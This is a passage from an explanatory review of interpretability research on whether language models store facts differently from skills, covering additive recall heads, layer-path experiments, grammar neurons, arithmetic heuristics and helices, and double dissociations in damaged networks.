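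Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the words of the relation and raise the scores of countries in general. Neither group alone reliably gives the answer, but the sum does. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Colosseum" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads reading "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
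| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two more mechanisms contribute. Mixed heads read both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the last token raise the scores of many answers of the right type, much as the country-reading heads do. Nichani and colleagues' transformer without MLPs works on the same principle.

The heads that read the subject do so whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The heads that read the relation also seem to work independently of the subject, since replacing the outputs of the strongest few with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. Both kinds of head also raise the scores of wrong answers, which can appear high in the final ranking. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

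So even a textbook case of recall involves something close to a skill. The heads that promote countries work for any subject, including one that was never in the training data, and by the sharing test they belong to every question that asks for a country. The contribution from "Colosseum" distinguishes Italy from Spain. Changing only this fact therefore requires changing that contribution while leaving the contribution from the country-promoting heads as it is. The mixed heads make this harder because the vectors they read at the relation words already contain some information about the subject.

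Additive recall also shows that the number of parts involved is a poor measure of the number of steps. Ten heads that each add a few points to "Italy" can work in parallel, since none depends on another's result. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models use this arrangement because it takes fewer successive steps. They illustrate it with divisibility by six. A number gets one point if it is divisible by two and another if it is divisible by three. Subtracting 1.5 then leaves only multiples of six above zero. This skill works for any whole number, and the network of Nanda and colleagues that learned modular addition also added up scores from five circles. Summing weak contributions therefore doesn't show whether a network is recalling a fact or using a skill.

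The account could also explain why facts work in only one direction. The heads read "Colosseum" and raise the score for "Italy". Strengthening that link in training does not strengthen a link from "Italy" to "Colosseum". This fits the one-way edits that Meng and colleagues found.

The evidence comes from only 106 hand-written prompts over ten relations, and the answers are mostly common words such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism matters. They classed a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject as from the relation, and they call such boundaries somewhat arbitrary. They also found preliminary signs that the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject in larger models.

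### One matrix for many subjects

If the subject's vector holds many attributes, the way to get one of them out could be complicated or simple. Evan Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2023 that for many relations it is close to linear. Write *s* for the enriched vector of a subject such as France. For the relation "capital of" there is a matrix A and a vector b such that

A*s* + b ≈ the vector for the answer

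A and b are the same for France, Italy and Spain, and contain whatever is common to questions about capitals. Whatever is specific to France is in *s*. A database has a similar separation between its data and the program that reads it, so a row can be changed without changing the program.

A matrix can also memorize pairs, as an associative memory does, so the finding is informative only if A works for subjects that were not used to construct it. The model also may not use the information that a researcher can extract with a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues supply some evidence that it does, because a head that attends only to the subject's last token applies a fixed matrix to the vector there. One such head responded to basketball players and not to athletes in other sports. Another was less selective and extracted a country's name together with its currency and cities. Closely related attributes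 may be encoded close together in the subject's vector, in which case a matrix that extracts the country would also pick up some information about the capital.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

None of this explains how the early MLPs turn a name into a vector that encodes many attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain it neuron by neuron for one kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B recalls. Names make a good test because many athletes are called Michael and several are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can look up the sport.

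They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. Run on their own, these layers gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. But the researchers couldn't explain how the layers did this, or trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a whole name, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and add that person's attributes in a single step. The experiments counted against it, and for each hypothesis that failed, there were several similar ones that were harder to refute. In the end, the researchers recommended treating the early layers as a black box that converts names into vectors.

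In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team argued that this outcome should not have been surprising. The post defines pure memorization as a task in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing which answers are common. In such a task, the network's intermediate values don't represent anything general. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on for the other athletes, and that list is the best possible description of the neuron. The network adds up thousands of such lists, which training has adjusted so that the totals give the right answers.

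Such a list can describe a neuron in any network, as long as the number of inputs is finite. But in a network that has learned something general, some neurons also have a shorter description. The post's example is an image-classifier neuron that detects a vertical edge on the left of the picture.

This argument supports the version of the steps test based on intermediate results. The carried 1 in a child's sum and the angles in the modular addition network are useful for many other sums. If Google DeepMind is right, recalling an arbitrary fact can take five layers without producing any intermediate result that is useful elsewhere. Recall and calculation would then differ in kind even if they took the same number of layers.

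However, the conclusion rests partly on a failed search, and someone may yet find structure that the team missed. It also applies only to fully arbitrary facts. Which sport an athlete plays is not quite arbitrary, since the athlete's last name alone predicts it better than chance. The post puts such cases in a separate category, memorization with rules of thumb. Its linguistic example is English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. One could expect meaningful intermediate results for the rule and none for the exceptions.

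### How many layers a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They tested two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36. For each model they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should yield "German".

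They used two operations, both applied only at the positions of the subject's name. The first, called lock, takes the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies them into every later layer. Later tokens can still attend to these vectors, but the model can't change them. If the model still answers "German", it needed no further processing of the name after that layer. The earliest such layer was on average 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20.

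These numbers are small compared with those for GPT-2 XL, where subject vectors kept gaining attributes up to layer 40. The two results are compatible because the lock test requires only one attribute from the vector. Most of the prompts also put the relation before the name, so the model has already processed "mother tongue" when it reaches "Merkel" and could retrieve just the language. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, but few prompts put the name first.

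The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. The researchers feed the name's embedding (its initial vectors) straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At the skipped layers, they insert vectors from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Because the skipped layers then hold only information about Gates, they were unnecessary if the model still answers "German" and necessary if it switches to "English".

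A search builds the path by jumping from the embedding to the farthest layer it can reach without losing the answer. It then repeats this from each layer where it lands, until it reaches one whose output is enough to produce the answer. In the paper's illustration, jumping to layer 5 fails but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8.

The average path had a length of 5.91 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. These lengths include the embedding, so the paths used 4.91 and 6.97 layers on average. Qwen's average end point is also 7.97, but this is a coincidence. Layers are numbered from 0, so a path ending there spans 8.97 layers, of which Qwen's paths skip 2.0 on average. The lengths hardly changed when the researchers gave the skipped layers earlier vectors of the same subject instead of vectors for Gates.

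At least one layer could be skipped in 33.1% of LLaMA's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's. The word "non-contiguous" in the title therefore suits Qwen better than LLaMA, where about two thirds of the paths run through the first few layers without skipping any. One would expect unbroken paths like these if the model had to do some general processing of every name before it could look up anything.

If each layer were a step in working out the answer, harder questions might need more layers. Questions about a continent did sometimes take fewer layers than questions about a company's headquarters, but the ranking of question types by number of layers differed between the two models.

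Hochman and colleagues also tested what the finished vectors can do by themselves. The table gives the percentage of cases where the model failed to answer correctly after each change. Alternative paths are second routes the researchers found in a further search.

| Change at the subject's positions | LLaMA, primary path | LLaMA, alternative path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
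| After the path ends, another subject's vectors replace the finished ones | 99.50 | 94.95 | 99.40 | 94.35 |
| Later layers get the finished vectors, earlier layers another subject's | 44.50 | 76.60 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Path layers and later layers get the finished vectors, skipped layers another subject's | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.20 | 64.55 |
| All layers get the finished vectors | 37.00 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

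The first row means that the model nearly always needs the finished vectors. The second means that in LLaMA they are enough on their own for a little over half of the facts. For the other facts, later tokens seem to need earlier versions of the subject's vectors too. The failures may exaggerate this need, because early layers normally never receive finished vectors, and the unfamiliar input may itself disrupt the model. Qwen fails even more often in the last row than in the second, although no misleading information about another subject is left in the last row.

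A separate test measured how often later tokens have to draw information from the subject at some layer on the path, before the path ends. This was necessary for 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. For about 15% of all paths, it was necessary as early as layer 0, where the model can hardly have retrieved anything. This may be because the model sometimes carries the name itself forward and does part of the recall at later tokens, which the path method does not cover.

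### Backup routes

In searching for a second route, the researchers no longer required the path to end where the normal one does. They found a different working path in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen. These paths are longer, with average lengths of 9.47 and 10.47, and end much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. In roughly a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

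If a path that leaves out layer 4 still leads to "German", layer 4 can't be the only place that holds the fact. But the 80.1% counts every path that differs at all from the first one, so the two paths may still share a single layer that holds the fact. The maps of layer use make this less likely as a general explanation, because they show that the alternatives rely on deeper layers overall. However, the maps are averages over all prompts, so they can't rule it out for a particular fact.

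It is also unclear whether the model ever uses the second route without intervention. Hochman and colleagues found these routes only by intervening, and they allow that they may be remnants of training. The depth of a route also depends on the method. When the skipped layers no longer carried information about another subject, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

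The search always takes the longest jump available, so it can miss other routes, and the paper presents its estimate of redundancy as a lower bound. It can also miss shorter routes, because a long jump early on may force the model to use more layers later. The averages of about five and seven layers could therefore be too high. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it does not show whether the attention part or the MLP part made a layer necessary.

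A fact stored in several places would be harder to remove, but the model would still be storing it. Backup routes are therefore better evidence against the idea that each fact has one location than against the idea that a model stores facts.

### Differences between models

Most of the early evidence came from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly recalled facts per model. In a version of causal tracing, GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar effect in the early MLPs at the last subject token. Qwen models, and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, showed a strong effect in early attention as well. They conclude that in these models attention contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

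Its other experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. The researchers restored a clean vector but fixed either the attention layers or the MLPs at the outputs they gave under noise. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fixing the most important attention layer reduced the benefit of restoring the vector by 8%, while fixing the most important MLP layer reduced it by 84%. In a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the figures were about 0% and 84%. Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the method, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They therefore switched the attention or MLP layers off entirely and counted how many related words remained in the model's output. In this test, blocking early attention did substantial damage in the Qwen models.

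That damage does not show that early attention stores the facts, because switching it off would disrupt the lookup even if the MLPs stored every fact. The model has to move "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" before any MLP there can look up the basketball player, and only attention can do this. Qwen models may depend on this step more than GPT models do, or their attention may store more of the content.

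The pattern also doesn't follow the model families neatly. LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like Qwen when the researchers switched parts off, and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models their developers had started from. This suggests that the differences arise in the original training or design, but the families differ in data, tokenization and architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

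Diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in any order, are a harder test. A left-to-right model may recall facts at the subject's name because it processes the name before it reads the words that follow. A diffusion model reads in both directions, so it could use the question to determine which facts to recall. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* nevertheless found the same site, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA is stronger evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right Qwen model.

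The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models, even for facts that both models predicted with similar confidence. Qwen and Dream also showed some effect in early attention, which supports part of what Choe and colleagues reported, but the MLPs remained the main site in both. Across these models, the position where recall begins is much more consistent than the relative contribution of each part of a layer.

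### Whether several layers make recall a procedure

Hochman and colleagues call the common view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", and conclude that knowledge is distributed over many layers that must work together. Their experiments are good evidence that several layers must process a name before the model can answer. They are weaker evidence that knowledge is distributed because, as the researchers note, a layer can be necessary for different reasons.

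A model might recall Merkel's mother tongue through a path of five layers. The first two might combine the tokens of her name into a vector that represents her, the third might add the information that she speaks German, and the last two might turn that information into a form that attention can extract. Removing any of the five would lose the answer, but only the third would hold the fact. If each layer instead added part of "German", the fact would have no single location.

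Hochman and colleagues report a result that seems to count against the first possibility, that the model first identifies Merkel and then looks her up. They looked on each path for a point where the vector identifies the person well enough for the model to write out the full name, and found one in only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. But the test detects an identity only in a form that the model can convert back into a name, and a vector could identify her without being in that form.

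Comparing the paths for related facts would be more informative. Layers that prepare the name should appear in the paths for Merkel's mother tongue, birthplace and profession. Layers that convert the answer should appear in the paths for other people who speak German. A layer that holds the fact of Merkel's mother tongue should be missing from the paths for her other facts and for other German speakers, and damaging the right weights in it should stop the model from recalling her mother tongue but not her birthplace. The paper reports that different relations use somewhat different layers, but this doesn't distinguish the three roles, since languages and birthplaces might need different preparation or conversion.

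Even a fact spread over five layers could be separable, as the answers of the two-weight network are. Recall would be a procedure in the sense that addition is one if it used a meaningful intermediate result that other answers also depended on. Some factual questions seem to require such a result. To complete "The largest church in the world is located in the city of", a person would first think of the church and then of its city. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a model might complete even this sentence in a single pass, by adding up contributions.

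The path lengths also lack a comparison, because Hochman and colleagues tested only facts. Their results therefore don't show whether five or seven layers is a lot. If the same method found that a two-digit sum or a verb ending needed about as many, the number of layers would not distinguish facts from skills.

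## Whether grammar and arithmetic can be located in the same way as facts

Most experiments that located facts searched only for facts. If the same search also finds grammar in a few neurons, finding a few neurons behind "Dublin" is no evidence that facts are stored in a special way. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* by applying knowledge neurons, causal tracing and ROME to grammatical agreement, such as the rule that "these" goes with "horses" and "this" with "horse". Agreement is a skill by the reach test, because somebody who has just learned the made-up noun "wug" can say "these wugs".

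### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs in a single respect that makes it ungrammatical. For example, BLiMP pairs "Carl cures those horses" with "Carl cures that horses". Niu and colleagues tested three kinds of agreement: between determiner and noun, between subject and verb, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. They searched for neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. For comparison, they used the same facts as Dai and colleagues.

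In the main test, BERT had to fill in a missing determiner. The researchers took 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun, put each into 1,000 sentences and scored every MLP neuron by how much it contributed to predicting the right word. One neuron passed the cut-off for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another passed it for most singular combinations and no plural ones. Both neurons are in BERT's top three layers.

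Silencing the plural neuron made plural determiners less probable and most singular ones more probable. It also affected "two", "both" and "several", although the search for the neuron had used only four words. The word "scattered" became less probable too, even though it isn't grammatically plural, since one can write "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. It might instead represent the idea of more than one thing, which would also explain the effect on "scattered".

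Silencing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of determiner. The share of main pairs in which BERT preferred the right one fell from 100% to 94.8%, and accuracy in three related sets fell by less than three percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the fact edits had to insert a particular new answer and were made in other models. But both suggest that a handful of neurons can influence an answer without determining it.

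### How consistent the neurons are

Niu and colleagues used three measures of localization. The first is the number of neurons that score highly in at least 70% of the prompts for an item. The second is the percentage to which they had to move that cut-off to be left with two to five neurons. The third compares the whole pattern of scores across prompts, from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. On all three, a higher value means that the same neurons matter in more of the prompts. These are the ranges for determiner–noun agreement and for the relations in the factual data:

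| | Neurons at the 70% cut-off | Final cut-off | Similarity of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, agreement | 1.9–9.8 | 62–78% | 0.55–0.67 |
| BERT, facts | 0.2–29.0 | 52–96% | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.1–1.3 | 45–62% | 0.15–0.24 |
| GPT-2, facts | 1.5–42.1 | 65–95% | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2, agreement | 3.4–4.9 | 44–48% | 0.24–0.48 |
| LLaMA-2, facts | 0.04–18.1 | 36–80% | 0.16–0.80 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that grammar and facts are localized to a similar degree. In BERT and LLaMA-2, scores for grammatical agreement fall within the range for facts, but that range is so wide that almost any score would. In GPT-2, agreement has lower scores than every factual relation on all three measures, which counts against their conclusion.

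In BERT, the neurons for grammar and for facts were both mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the older view that BERT handles grammar in lower layers than meaning. But neurons so close to the output may only help to express an answer, and the same may be true of the neurons Dai and colleagues found for facts.

### Tracing and editing a verb

Causal tracing gave a less uniform result. For facts, GPT-2 XL relies on middle MLPs at the end of the subject and on attention later. For subject–verb agreement, the MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, after attention had peaked at about layer 25. Niu and colleagues argue that this doesn't separate grammar from facts, because many individual facts don't show the usual pattern either. But the model may be guessing some of those facts, and Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL uses late MLPs when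 it guesses. Tracing may therefore still distinguish agreement from memorized facts.

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model then also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but still used a plural verb after "The pilots near the taxi drivers". They regard this as a failure because a change to the rule would have affected the pilots too. The example is only an illustration, and they report no success rate for it, but it provides a comparison that earlier editing experiments lacked. ROME changed the verb for one subject and not for another, much as it can change where the model places the Space Needle without changing where it places Seattle's other landmarks. An edit can therefore be confined to one subject even when the original answer probably came from a rule.

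ROME's factual edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, but did much worse when the test used a synonym or reversed the relation. For example, after an edit to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that the view of MLPs as a store of knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification". They argue that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", which affect word choice but do not amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

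### Whether the method finds storage everywhere

The result could mean that a model stores grammar in the same way as facts. Niu and colleagues suggest that both may depend on the same mechanism, though they deny that it stores knowledge. The result could also mean that the method finds "storage" for any behavior it is applied to. The adjustable cut-off guarantees that the search returns few neurons, so their small number is not a finding. And if a model confidently predicts a word, some neurons will usually raise that word's probability. The same search would probably find neurons for copying a stranger's name from earlier in the prompt, even though the weights can't store the fact that the name appears there.

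But the procedure did not guarantee that the same neuron would appear in every plural combination. Two facts with the same relation, by contrast, shared little more than one neuron on average. By the sharing test, the plural neuron is part of a skill. The comparison is somewhat unfair to facts, because the plural combinations all need one of two words, whereas two countries usually have different capitals.

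*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found even wider sharing. The three kinds of agreement that Niu and colleagues studied used overlapping units in English, and different kinds of agreement also overlapped in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more of these units. A method that picked out arbitrary units would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although similar languages often also share vocabulary.

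### Compact handles on a task

Researchers can also control a skill through a single vector. If a prompt lists "hot, cold; big, small; fast," a language model will usually continue with "slow". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors that represent the task and are taken from a model's activity on such prompts. Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream can make the model give an antonym even when the prompt contains no examples.

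Adding the vector in the late layers has almost no effect. If the vector worked simply by raising the scores of likely answers, adding it there should work too, because those layers are closest to the output. The paper therefore calls the vectors references to functions, like the names of subroutines, because later layers still have to carry out the function.

Giving a country's capital is also a task, and one vector for it could work for both France and Italy. But this vector would contain no information about Paris. It would belong to the part of recall that resembles a skill, like the single matrix that Hernandez and colleagues used to extract an attribute from many subjects.

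*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) looks for skills in the weights instead. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model a little. The paper copies a few of the changed weights into the original model and leaves the rest as they were:

grafted weights = γ ⊙ fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) ⊙ original weights

Here γ is a list with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The skill counts as localized if the copied set is tiny and the grafted model does about as well as the fully fine-tuned one.

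Grafting uses values that ordinary training produced, whereas ROME computes its own change. But the search accepts any small set of weights that works, so finding one doesn't rule out others. The copied weights may also only trigger abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Still, facts are not unique in being controllable from a small part of the network.

### One addition, neuron by neuron

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic, focusing on the 32-layer Llama3-8B. It used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300, so that each number and each answer was a single token. Its findings suggest how the model would add 132 and 122.

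The first MLP adds information about each number at that number's position. One neuron there responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the plus sign to the last position, where the model produces the answer. Six heads are enough for addition. From about layer 16, the MLPs at that position raise the score of the right answer.

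Nikankin and colleagues read each neuron in these MLPs as a key-value pair, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues had done for ordinary text. The key is a numerical pattern, and the value raises the scores of certain tokens. In layer 31, one neuron responds to sums around the 250s, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 132 and 122 do. It doesn't directly promote their sum, 254, but probably supplies information that later neurons use.

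Other neurons respond to answers with a certain last digit, or to answers that leave a certain remainder. None of them identifies 254 alone, but their votes add up. With invented scores, it might look like this:

| | 254 | 255 | 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for answers in the 250s | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons for answers ending in 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neurons for even answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

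About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this part of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern. These matches are approximate, because they required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that fitted the pattern. But silencing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts.

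The model's wrong answers had more matching neurons on average than its right ones, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorization.

### Where sums stop resembling facts

This closely resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found when a model names the Colosseum's country. In both cases, many weak contributions identify the right answer only when added together.

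The arithmetic mechanism differs from the factual one in how many cases it covers. Promoting "Italy" as an answer depends on a link between the Colosseum and Italy, which the model has to learn from text about the Colosseum. A neuron for answers in the 250s promotes those answers in any sum that has one, including sums the model has never seen. Two operands from 0 to 300 make 90,601 ordered pairs, and Llama3-8B adds 97% of them correctly using about 3,200 neurons in its later layers, along with the attention heads and the first MLP, so each of these neurons must help with many sums. Nikankin and colleagues didn't check which sums occurred in the training text, so the neurons' patterns are better evidence that they apply broadly than the 97% accuracy is.

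These neurons also have a limited reach, since one for answers in the 250s doesn't help produce 7,254. On the same range of operands, GPT-J answered only 23% of additions correctly and Pythia-6.9B 30%. A program for column addition would handle all three-digit sums equally well.

Sums also differ from facts in where the answer first appears. In factual recall, attention can often extract the answer from the subject's vector. In a sum, one number such as 132 doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to combine both numbers first. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise places arithmetic neurons mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas factual recall typically begins at the subject in early or middle layers. This difference may come more from the number of inputs than from arithmetic being a skill. To recall who won a match between two teams, a model would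 also have to combine both names first.

### Adding on circles

A rival account gives addition much more structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a mixture of *a* itself and

cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

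Each pair places the number on a circle, and T is how far one counts to go around it once. The circles and the straight line for *a* together form a "generalized helix."

On the circle for T = 10, 37 lies 0.7 of a turn round and 48 lies 0.8. Adding these gives 1.5 turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle for T = 100, 0.37 and 0.48 of a turn add up to 0.85, which corresponds to 85. This circle alone would be enough if the angles were exact, but 85 and 86 are less than four degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle for T = 10, so using both circles makes the answer more reliable. Unlike column addition, this method needs no carrying. The small network of Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a similar method for modular addition, the only task it had to learn.

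To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the first number in a prompt with a different one and then restored only the helix part of the original vector. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete vector. Restoring a standard statistical summary of the same size instead raised it by 6.13. Attention carries the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

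The evidence is weakest for the middle step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into a third. They allow that the models may also use other methods. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations across language models but concludes that models with similar representations can differ in how they function. Circles in the number vectors are therefore not enough to show that a model adds by rotating them.

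The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron whose response to the sum repeats every 10 favours one last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a pattern neuron. A neuron whose response repeats over a longer period favours a range of sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The accounts still differ on whether the neurons work independently or produce a common intermediate result, the helix for the sum, which later layers use.

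Such a result would be the same for 37 + 48 and for 40 + 45, as the steps test requires of a skill. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for meaningful intermediate results between an athlete's name and his sport and found none. This contrast is better evidence for a difference between sums and arbitrary facts than any comparison of locations or numbers of neurons. However, the contrast may be partly due to researchers already knowing which patterns to look for in arithmetic.

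### Small tables and carries

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by tracing how features, or meaningful patterns of activity, influence one another. One review of the paper describes "lookup table" features, including one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. According to the summary of the paper, the model uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports something similar in Llama, which uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as the days of the week.

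A feature for 6 and 9 is as close to a stored fact as anything in arithmetic, and it plays the same role as the chunk "3 + 4 = 7" in ACT-R. If it covers both orders, it applies to one in fifty pairs of numbers. Changing it would therefore alter many sums but leave most unchanged, so it falls between the textbook fact and the textbook skill on the separability test.

To add longer numbers, a model must handle carries. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which errors in ten-digit addition tended to be off by one, because noise had pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. This suggests a calculation that went slightly wrong, since a gap in a memorized table would not be expected to produce a neighbouring digit in particular.

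*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows that a transformer can represent the carry explicitly. A small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers stores the carry at the spaces in the text, where different carry values lie around a ring. According to the paper, this is consistent with the evidence that large language models rely on heuristics, because those models' training data never required them to carry systematically.

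## Experiments that damage one ability and test the others

Neurons that help a model do arithmetic may also have other functions. One way to find out is to damage part of the model and then retest everything it could do before. If it can no longer recall facts but can still do arithmetic, the two abilities must depend on different weights to some extent. Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar conclusions from patients with brain damage, and the problems they encountered also apply to networks.

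### Patients with opposite losses

A single patient who loses one ability but keeps another is weak evidence that the two depend on separate systems. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can still walk but can't run. Running uses the same knee as walking but demands more of it. Similarly, the amnesic patients who learned to read mirror-reversed words might have had one weakened memory system that was still good enough for skills. That explanation is much harder to defend if other patients show the reverse pattern, with skills lost and facts intact. Neuropsychologists call the two patterns together a double dissociation, and many regard it as the best initial evidence that two abilities depend on separate modules.

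In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients whose losses roughly match the division between facts and skills. KT could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular ones. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Reading a made-up word aloud requires applying spelling rules, whereas the long vowel in an irregular word like "pint" has to come from memory. KT seems to have kept the rules and lost the exceptions, and WB seems to have done the reverse. One theory of reading therefore has separate routes for rules and whole words.

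Bullinaria also warns of a false kind of double dissociation. Suppose one system performs two tasks, and mild damage hurts the first task more while severe damage hurts the second more. A patient with mild damage and a patient with severe damage will then show opposite patterns, even though the same system is damaged in both.

### A double dissociation without modules

The best-known counterexample to inferring modules from double dissociations is a neural network. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that pronounced written words by first working out their meanings. The network represented each meaning as a set of features, such as "has legs" or "made of wood". One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning. Another looped between the meaning units and some extra "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on an exact meaning.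 Damaging the connections from the letters mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, such as "loss", while damaging the clean-up loop mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, such as "cow".

The network used the same connections for abstract and concrete words, although by the usual reasoning it would have had a separate module for each. McClelland and Lupyan's *Commentary on Thomas* attributes the result to the concrete words having more features, which let them benefit more from the loop and depend less on the connections from the letters.

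Plaut also found that the same kind and amount of damage could have different effects. Malharin and colleagues reported that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each version ten times, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random to simulate 100 patients. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

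The rare opposite cases may be due to chance. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the two tails of a bell curve. Most damaged copies of the network lose about as much of one ability as of the other, but a few in each tail lose much more of one than the other. A neuropsychologist who studies only the most striking patients could easily conclude, wrongly, that there are two mechanisms.

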